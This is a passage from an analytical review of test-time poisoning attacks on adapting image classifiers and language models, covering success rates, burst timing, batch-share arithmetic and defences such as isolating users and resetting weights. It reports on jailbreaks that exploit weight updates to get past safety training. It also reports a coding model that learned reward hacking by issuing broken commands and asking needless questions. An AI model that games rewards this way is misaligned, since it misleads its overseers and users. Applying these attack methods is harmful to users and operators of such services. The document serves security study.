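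The success rate can also grow faster than the number of poisoned inputs. Against TENT on CIFAR-100-C, doubling the poison from 10 inputs to 20 almost tripled the success rate. This is likely because a victim's answer changes only when the total distortion is large enough to push another class ahead. If many victims are just short of that point, a few more poisoned images can change the answers for all of them.

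The trigger attack requires the attacker to supply a larger share of the batch. Its high success rates came from batches in which the attacker supplied half of the images. Nguyen and Nguyen also varied the share at random from batch to batch. When every share between 10% and 50% was equally likely, the trigger attack succeeded about 60% of the time on average, compared with about 14% for the adapted attack of Rifat and colleagues and about 9% for that of Su and colleagues. When most batches had a share near 10%, the trigger attack still averaged about 38%, while the other two stayed below 10%.

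The 38% success rate is an average over batches with different shares of poisoned images, so it is not the rate for batches with a 10% share. Batches with larger shares may account for much of it. However, the attacker in the main experiments practised on simulated batches in which 40% to 60% of the images were poisoned. An attacker who expected a small share might do better by practising on batches with a small share.

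### Subtler alterations take more inputs

An attacker can often make up for smaller alterations by sending more images. In the earlier example of a single normalised channel, a poison share $p$ with activation $a$ moved the batch mean by $pa$. An attacker who can push the activation only half as far therefore needs twice the share for the same shift.

Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off on ImageNet-C. With five poisoned inputs, a bound of 32/255 on the alterations barely reduced DIA's success. With a bound of 8/255, which makes the poisoned images almost indistinguishable from the originals, the attack needed 32 inputs, about a sixth of the batch, to come close to 100% success, compared with 16 without a bound.

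They also tested poison disguised as snow or fog. For snow, the attacker adds artificial snow to clean photographs and adjusts the snow to harm the victim model, instead of changing pixels freely. The poisoned images are then mixed into a batch of other snowy photographs, where a person would struggle to pick them out. With 20 poisoned images in a batch of 200, the snow attack succeeded 64% of the time against the method that only refreshes batch statistics and 68% against TENT. The fog attack succeeded 84% and 76% of the time. With 20 undisguised images, the attack had succeeded every time across all 15 corruptions. The snow and fog results rest on small samples, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

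An attack disguised as weather is a problem for any defence based on a pixel limit. Snow changes many pixels by large amounts, so it breaks an 8/255 bound, yet it looks natural among images taken in a snowstorm. The bound is a convenient measure of how much an attacker has altered an image, but whether staff would notice depends on what the other images look like.

The trigger attack's success rate also fell against all five adaptation methods when Nguyen and Nguyen lowered the perturbation bound from 16/255 to 8/255 and then to 4/255.

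### Why the attacker's calculations cost no queries

Su and colleagues count every image the attacker submits, but not the calculations on the attacker's own surrogate, which the operator never sees. With 40 rounds of search, a batch of 100 poisoned images takes 4,000 image evaluations on the surrogate and 100 submissions to the service.

Su and colleagues tested between 10 and 60 rounds of search on CIFAR-10-C. They call these "query counts", but all the queries go to the surrogate. TENT's error under the high-entropy attack was 66.95% after 10 rounds and 74.36% after 20, and more rounds made no further difference. EATA's error under the low-entropy attack rose from 39.70% at 20 rounds to 45.20% at 40, then levelled off at about 46%. An attacker therefore needs only modest computing for each image.

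The other attacks also do their searching in private. Cong and colleagues use 200 rounds for each image aimed at TENT. Wu and colleagues use 500, as do Nguyen and Nguyen. A cap on how many images an account may submit therefore limits the quantity of poison but not its quality. The cap is more effective against an attacker without a good surrogate, who has to learn from the service by trial and error. It also restricts the attack of Hoang and colleagues, which finds its poison by submitting ordinary images and waiting for mistakes.

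### Steady or concentrated poison

Su and colleagues compared spreading poison over the whole stream with concentrating it in a short period. They concluded that concentrated poison generally does more harm, perhaps because consecutive poisoned batches distort the updates more effectively. Their averages only weakly support this conclusion. The table shows the change in average error rate, in percentage points, when they concentrated the poison.

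| | High-entropy attack | Low-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | +1.3 | −1.0 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.0 | −0.1 |

Timing affected some individual methods more, though not always in the same direction. Under the low-entropy attack on CIFAR-10-C, concentrating the poison raised EATA's error from 45.20% to 50.97% but lowered RPL's from 51.99% to 46.66%.

These figures are averages over all the benign inputs in the stream, which can hide the main advantage of a burst. If an attacker ruined a service's answers for one hour and the model then recovered, the day's error rate would rise by only a few points, even though most answers during that hour would have been wrong. An attacker who cares about a particular hour needs to know the peak error rate, which the published averages don't give.

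### Does the poison have to come first?

Su and colleagues criticise TePA, Cong and colleagues' attack, because all its poison arrives before adaptation begins. This fairly describes TePA's main experiments, in which the model receives only poison before the researchers test it. But Cong and colleagues state in their threat model that the attacker can't control the order in which inputs arrive and that the model may already have adapted to an unknown number of inputs. They also tested other orders on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

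One test mixed poison at random into a stream of clean inputs. The stream had 100 images for TTT and DUA, and 40 batches of 200 images for TENT and RPL. Accuracy fell for every adaptation method as the share of poison rose. TTT's accuracy on uncorrupted images was 93.43% without poison, 88.50% when half the images were poisoned and 86.60% when 80% were.

Poisoning 20% of the inputs lowered TENT's accuracy by 2.9 points on uncorrupted images, 6.6 on glass blur, 4.9 on fog and 11.6 on low contrast. Part of this loss is probably improvement that TENT would otherwise have made. Forty clean batches would have raised its accuracy on glass blur from about 63.9% to 68.3%. If the 6.6-point drop is measured from 68.3%, the poisoned model ended up at about 61.7%, two points below where it began. In that case, the poison mostly stopped the model from adapting, which still defeats the purpose of using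 TENT.

Another test varied whether the model adapted to clean images before the attack. One hundred poisoned images lowered TTT's accuracy on glass blur by 36.9 points if the model had not adapted to anything before, and by 22.6 points if it had already adapted to 5,000 clean images. With 200 poisoned images, the drops were 37.7 and 32.8 points. Adapting to clean images first therefore gave some protection, but doubling the number of poisoned images removed most of it, even though they were still less than 4% of all the images the model had processed.

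These two tests answer much of the criticism. TePA can do harm when its poison arrives among other inputs or after them.

Cong and colleagues also measured how well the model recovers when clean images follow poisoned ones. For DUA on glass blur, accuracy returned to 66.60% when 500 clean images followed 50 poisoned ones and to 66.17% when they followed 500, so ten times as much poison made almost no lasting difference. When 500 poisoned images followed 500 clean ones, accuracy was 44.43%.

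DUA's update rule explains this. Once the model has adapted to many images, each new one replaces about 0.5% of the stored statistics, so after 500 clean images the earlier statistics have a weight of only $0.995^{500}$, or about 8%. Their weight is much higher after only 100 clean images, and accuracy was still only 64.47% when 100 clean images followed 20 poisoned ones.

How long the damage lasts depends on how busy the service is. At a million inputs a day, the 500 clean images needed for recovery arrive in about 43 seconds, so an attacker would have to keep sending poison to keep DUA's accuracy down. At 500 inputs a day, recovery would take a day.

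Recovery may also be less reliable outside these tests, because the clean images that repaired the model had the same corruption as the ones used to measure its accuracy. When Cong and colleagues let a model adapt to one corruption and tested it on another, the effect was unpredictable, and accuracy sometimes fell. A model poisoned in fog might not recover properly if the next inputs show snow. TENT can also deteriorate on CIFAR-100-C without any attacker, so benign inputs after an attack might worsen the damage there.

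### An illustration: getting ten images into one batch

DIA's best-known result needs ten poisoned images in a batch of 200. The following hypothetical example shows how often an attacker would get that many images into a batch by chance.

Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day and puts them at random into 5,000 batches of 200. An attacker who sends 1% of the traffic, or 10,000 images a day, gets an average of two places per batch. If $X$ is the number of places in one batch, the chance of at least ten is

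$$P(X\ge 10)=\sum_{k=10}^{200}\binom{200}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{200-k}\approx 0.00004$$

This is about one batch in 25,000, or one every five days. A particular victim would almost never be in that batch. An attacker who didn't care whom they harmed could reach up to 190 people every five days, using 50,000 images.

The result depends heavily on both the attacker's share and the number of images the attack needs:

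| Attacker's share of traffic | Batches with at least 5 poisoned inputs | Batches with at least 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2% | 0.004% |
| 2% | 37% | 0.75% |
| 5% | 97% | 55% |

Doubling the attacker's share of the traffic from 1% to 2% makes a batch with ten or more poisoned inputs almost 200 times as likely. If five images are enough, an attacker with a 1% share gets that many into about one batch in 19. But DIA's success rates don't apply directly, because Wu and colleagues fitted the poison to the exact batch it would join. An attacker who sends images at random can't do that or choose which of their images end up together.

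An attacker who sends images in a burst relies much less on chance. At this rate of traffic, a batch fills in about 17 seconds. If the service batches images in order of arrival, the attacker needs 19 images instead of 50,000, because sending them almost at once puts at least ten in the same batch, even if the burst is split between two batches.

The attacker can also make up a larger share of each batch by sending the daily budget of 10,000 images in a shorter period. The images could fill 5% of every batch for about four and a half hours, or half of every batch, as in the main trigger experiments, for about a quarter of an hour. An attacker who knows roughly when the victim's image will arrive could therefore cover that period while sending no more than 1% of the day's traffic.

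Batch size also affects how often an attacker gets a large share of a batch by chance. If traffic is mixed randomly and the attacker sends 1% of it, they would hold at least 5% of a batch of 20 about 18% of the time, because one image is enough. In a batch of 2,000 they would need 100 images, which they would practically never get by chance. Large batches therefore protect well against thinly spread poison, but an attacker can still fill 5% of one by sending a few hundred images in a burst.

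An operator could weaken bursts by pooling inputs and shuffling them before forming batches. With an hour's traffic in the pool, a burst of 19 images would be scattered among about 200 batches. Two of the images might well land in the same batch, but the chance that any batch would get three is only about 2%. Users would wait up to an hour for their answers, which might be acceptable for sorting an archive of photographs but not for reading road signs.

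## Which real systems fit these assumptions?

The main experiments assume that one adapting model serves many unrelated users and learns from all of them. There appears to be no public record of a commercial service that does this without labels, or of anyone poisoning one. Some real systems partly fit these assumptions, but their attackers would see different things and harm different people than in the experiments.

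### Who could poison whom

| | What the attacker can see | Whom they can harm | Effect of isolating users | Effect of regular resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service that mixes customers' inputs | Answers to their own inputs, and the source model if it is public | Customers in the same batch, and later ones if the weights change | Ends the harm to other customers | End lasting harm, but not harm within a batch |
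| Device that adapts only to its owner | Perhaps the source model, from a similar device | The owner | None, because the device is already isolated | Limit how long the harm lasts |
| Vehicle or fixed camera | The scene, and some of the system's behaviour | People who rely on that vehicle or camera | Little, because the attacker acts through the scene | Limit the harm to one trip or shift |
| Federated system | Every model the server sends out | All the other members | Ends the harm to others, and the sharing too | Remove past harm, but attackers can start again |

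A cloud operator could keep a separate set of adapted parameters for each customer. TENT adjusts 53,120 scale and shift parameters in a ResNet-50, which take up about 0.2 megabytes, so a million customers would need only about 200 gigabytes. This isolation works best when the customers are companies or hospitals with plenty of images. The remaining attackers are then people inside each organisation.

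A phone that adapts to its owner's photographs is a poor target because an outsider would have to get images onto it, for example through a group chat whose pictures the phone sorts automatically, and would harm only one person. Such phones may also be rare. Niu's 2025 workshop talk, *Adaptation in the Wild*, described the usual gradient-based adaptation methods as unstable, computationally demanding and often unsuitable for devices with limited resources.

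Factories are another place where a model might adapt to a single owner's data. According to Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026), MVTec Software has developed a deep-learning feature that adapts to changing production environments. With or without labels, such a system learns from one company's production line, so the most likely attacker is an employee or supplier who can put objects in front of the camera.

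An attacker can easily alter a large share of the inputs from a vehicle or street camera by changing what it films. A camera that records 30 frames a second fills a batch of 200 in under seven seconds, so a poster in view for that long would appear in every image. But the attacker controls only part of each frame, and the angle and light keep changing. The main experiments alter pixels digitally, so their success rates may not carry over to printed posters. If the poisoning did work, a car whose weights changed on one street could misread signs on the next.

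### The nearest documented relative

Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, retrains a shared model on what its users do. daily.dev, summarising the company's own account, reports that Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from real use, converts them into reward signals and releases a new version every five hours. For an earlier model that suggests code as people type, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

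This arrangement lets strangers influence one another, but it isn't TTA as the poisoning experiments define it, because the training signal comes from users' reactions to the model's work, which serve as rough labels. An attacker would have to fake those reactions, perhaps by accepting bad code from many accounts. They would also compete with a very large number of honest users, and any effect would take hours to appear.

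Cursor's model learned bad behaviour without an attacker. It learned to issue broken commands, which avoided negative rewards, and to delay edits by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor noticed one of these problems through monitoring and changed the reward. An operator of a label-free service would have fewer signals to monitor.

No deployment has been documented, which weakens any claim that a threat model is realistic. Nobody can check Su and colleagues' rules, for example, against a working service. Researchers have had to guess whether an operator mixes customers' inputs in a batch, returns full probabilities or resets the weights, and these choices greatly affect the results. The lack of known incidents is only weak evidence of safety, since there may be few targets to attack.

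### Members who share their updates

Federated systems fit the experiments better in one way, because they are designed to share updates. *FedPoisonTTP* describes a threat model with one malicious member, but in its main experiments, five of the ten members are malicious. Each poisons half of every batch of 100 images, so a quarter of all images in the system are poisoned. That is far above the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for large federated systems, though a small group of hospitals or factories might have only ten members.

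The table gives the honest members' accuracy (%) without and with the attack. In the rows with sharing, the server averages everyone's updates.

| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| TENT, with sharing | 81.19 → 77.95 | 68.13 → 55.15 |
| TENT, without sharing | 81.08 → 80.97 | 68.59 → 67.18 |
| CoTTA, with sharing | 81.61 → 74.82 | 65.94 → 50.67 |
| CoTTA, without sharing | 81.78 → 78.45 | 66.24 → 61.73 |

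When members don't share updates, attackers can't affect anyone else, so something other than poison must explain the drops in those rows. The honest members may have had harder images than the group as a whole. With these drops subtracted, the attack lowered accuracy by about three points on CIFAR-10-C and 11 or 12 on CIFAR-100-C, with little difference between TENT and CoTTA. CoTTA therefore didn't show the clear advantage it had in Su and colleagues' CIFAR experiments.

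Sharing also brought almost no benefit. Without an attack, members who shared and members who adapted alone performed within half a percentage point of each other, so an operator with results like these could switch off sharing and lose very little. Federated adaptation might help more when each member has very little data, but then each poisoned image would probably matter more too.

The white-box attacker did only slightly better than the grey-box one. Against TENT, the high-entropy attack with feature matching reduced honest members' accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 77.41% in the white-box setting and 77.95% in the grey-box setting. On CIFAR-100-C, it reduced accuracy to 54.58% and 55.15%, respectively. The paper describes white-box attacks as consistently stronger, but TePA did more damage on CIFAR-10-C in the grey-box setting, where accuracy fell to 78.99%, than in the white-box setting, where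 it fell to 80.85%.

The small gap suggests that knowing the exact weights or other members' inputs doesn't help these attacks much. But in a federated system, even the grey-box attacker receives the latest shared model, so they start much closer to the adapting weights than a cloud customer would.

The DIA results help show how much the attack depends on sharing a batch with its victims, which Su and colleagues' experiments left open. White-box DIA barely affected honest members on CIFAR-10-C, who never share a batch with the poison and had 81.06% accuracy. Accuracy was 76.07% on the malicious members' own unaltered images, which do share batches with the poison. On CIFAR-100-C, accuracy was 65.91% for honest members and 59.60% for the malicious members' unaltered images. DIA's weakness in Su and colleagues' tests may therefore be due in large part to separate batches.

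*FedPoisonTTP* also concludes that more frequent aggregation makes the attack stronger. When aggregation increased from 75 rounds to 1,500, accuracy fell from 78.17% to 71.05% on CIFAR-10-C and from 63.47% to 47.01% on CIFAR-100-C. But the researchers added rounds by cutting each member's batch from 200 images to ten. TENT's batch statistics are less reliable with ten images even without an attack, so smaller batches could explain much of the drop. A fair test would vary how often the server averages while keeping the batch size fixed.

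### Streams that contain unfamiliar things

A deployed classifier also receives images of things it has no label for. Open-world test-time training is meant to separate these from familiar objects seen in bad conditions. For a classifier of animals and vehicles, this could mean separating handwritten digits from cats that are hard to recognise in the snow.

Pi, Wang and Pi (2025), in *Research on the robustness of the open-world test-time training model*, attacked one such method without using its weights or gradients. The attacker starts with an image that the model misclassifies, makes a small random change, submits the result and uses the returned label to decide whether to keep the change. Trial and error usually works poorly against a model that keeps changing, but here failed attempts can still help the attack because the model learns from every submission.

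The damage varied widely. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C images with snow, in a stream that also contained handwritten digits, fell from 88% to 24%. With frost, it fell only to 71%. A larger share of poison usually did more harm, but the pattern was irregular for one type of noise.

Pi and colleagues stress that the attack takes only 100 queries. But each query appears to be a whole batch, and their CIFAR-10-C batches hold 256 images. At the 60% poison share they highlight, 100 queries would include about 15,000 poisoned images. A limit on images per account would therefore be a bigger obstacle than one would expect for an attack of 100 queries.

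The recovery results are more worrying. After a run of benign images, accuracy returned to 86% in fog but was only 5% in snow, lower than just after the attack and below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. This is possibly because the model had started to classify familiar objects as unfamiliar, in which case more benign images might only reinforce the mistake. Most of the other combinations didn't recover much either. Resetting the model to its source weights would undo this damage, but more benign traffic might not.

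Pi and colleagues do not report a test in which someone resubmits unaltered images just as often, so repetition alone might cause some of the harm, as with the attack of Hoang and colleagues.

### Language models that update their weights

Researchers also use the term "test-time poisoning" for attacks that leave a language model's weights unchanged. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), for example, applies it to malicious prompts, examples and system instructions. These attacks work only while the malicious text is in the model's context, whereas an attack on the weights can persist after the text is gone.

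Most language models in public use don't give attackers this opening. Telling a model during a chat that it did a good job doesn't change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in January 2026. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* suggests that developers may not need such updates if models can keep months of work in their context. Three 2026 studies examine what would happen if services did update the weights while answering. Two of them concern jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to comply with requests that its safety training should make it refuse.

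*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) studied a service that adapts the model to each request and then resets it. A harmful request counted as successful if the model complied at least once in ten tries. Training the model briefly on the request alone raised the average success rate from 4% to 17%, although the two largest models hardly changed. When the attacker could also supply five example harmful requests, each paired with the opening words of a compliant answer, the rate was 95%.

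No dedicated service for this kind of training existed, so the researchers also used Tinker, a commercial service for fine-tuning models. On Tinker, the five-example attack eventually succeeded on every request against a model with 120 billion parameters, for less than two dollars. The weights reset after each answer, so the attack doesn't affect other customers' answers.

*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that trains a small add-on to the model, called an adapter, on each message in a conversation and discards it when the conversation ends. The attacker is an ordinary user who can't see the weights or the settings. They send 11 messages that move gradually from a harmless request towards a harmful one, then make the harmful request itself.

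Feng and colleagues sent the same messages to four models with weight updates on and off, which separates the effect of the updates from the effect of the conversation. Averaged over the models, updates raised the success rate from 34% to 47% for a single answer, and from 44% to 66% for the best of ten. Training on harmless text about the same subject, or on harmful text about a different subject, removed most of the increase.

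The effect may not spread far even if users shared an adapter. When Feng and colleagues removed the conversation but kept the adapted weights, the one model they tested this way complied with 8% of the final requests it had been prepared for and 2.1% of the others, compared with 1% before adaptation. They didn't test an adapter trained by many attackers.

Checking messages before training on them looks like a promising defence. An existing safety filter flagged all 100 attack conversations before the final request. The reported test included only attacks, so it didn't measure how many honest conversations the filter would interrupt. Monitoring the weights was much less successful. Antonelli and colleagues' detector caught every attack in their own tests with few false alarms, but it missed all 73 successful attacks when Feng and colleagues tried it on one model.

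The closest parallel to an attack that harms other users is in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026). In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers each question many times, treats the most common answer as correct and trains itself to give that answer more often. The researchers mixed jailbreak prompts into a stream of mathematics problems, with the jailbreak prompts making up 37.5% of the total. They measured the model's accuracy on the mathematics, which is what honest users would care about.

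The jailbreak prompts usually made the models safer. If a model already refuses most harmful requests, refusal wins the vote and the model learns to refuse more. One small model's compliance with a set of jailbreaks fell from 41% to 3%. But the models did worse at mathematics in every case. Without the added prompts, training raised a three-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 22% to 31.5%. With them, its accuracy ended between 18.1% and 21.7%, depending on the set of jailbreaks, so the attack left it less accurate than before training.

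An attacker can do more damage by putting a jailbreak and a mathematics problem in the same prompt and demanding answers to both. After adapting to such prompts, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model went from complying with about 1% of a separate set of harmful requests to 45%, and its mathematics accuracy fell to 3.3%. A filter that gives no reward unless the winning answer is a number stopped the plain jailbreak prompts in one test but failed against the combined prompts, whose answers end in a number. The attacker controlled the entire stream of prompts in the combined tests, so the damage a small group of users could do is unknown.

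When Khattar and colleagues added ordinary, harmless instructions instead of jailbreaks, the three-billion-parameter model's compliance with harmful requests still rose from 4% to 20%, and its mathematics accuracy again fell below its starting level. An operator might therefore have good reason not to deploy such a system even without an attacker.

### What real attackers do

Most of the image attacks need hundreds of rounds of calculation on a copy of the model. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against sophisticated attacks.

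Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared the six most studied kinds of attack with how organisations use AI. They note that researchers often study a model in isolation, whereas in practice it is one part of a larger system. In an adapting image service, other parts might resize or compress each image, limit how much an account can send, or pass doubtful cases to a person. These steps won't always help, and JPEG compression, for example, failed to stop the poison of Cong and colleagues. But experiments that leave them out probably overstate how easily an attack would work.

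Attackers' preference for simple tactics makes DIA and the trigger attack less plausible, but it is a weaker objection to poisoning in general, which can be simple. Random noise was enough to damage DUA, upside-down photographs disrupted test-time training, and Hoang and colleagues' attacker sent only unaltered images. Khattar and colleagues took most of their jailbreak prompts from existing collections. However, the simple image attacks mostly cause general disruption, which is of little use to an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer. That attacker would often have an easier option, such as covering a road sign instead of poisoning the model in the car that reads it.

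Evidence about real attackers may also become outdated quickly, because published code lets people run attacks that they couldn't design themselves. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes a network of decoy AI agents that the security company Zenity is using to gather newer evidence of how attackers behave. A decoy image service that adapted to its inputs could gather similar evidence about test-time poisoning.
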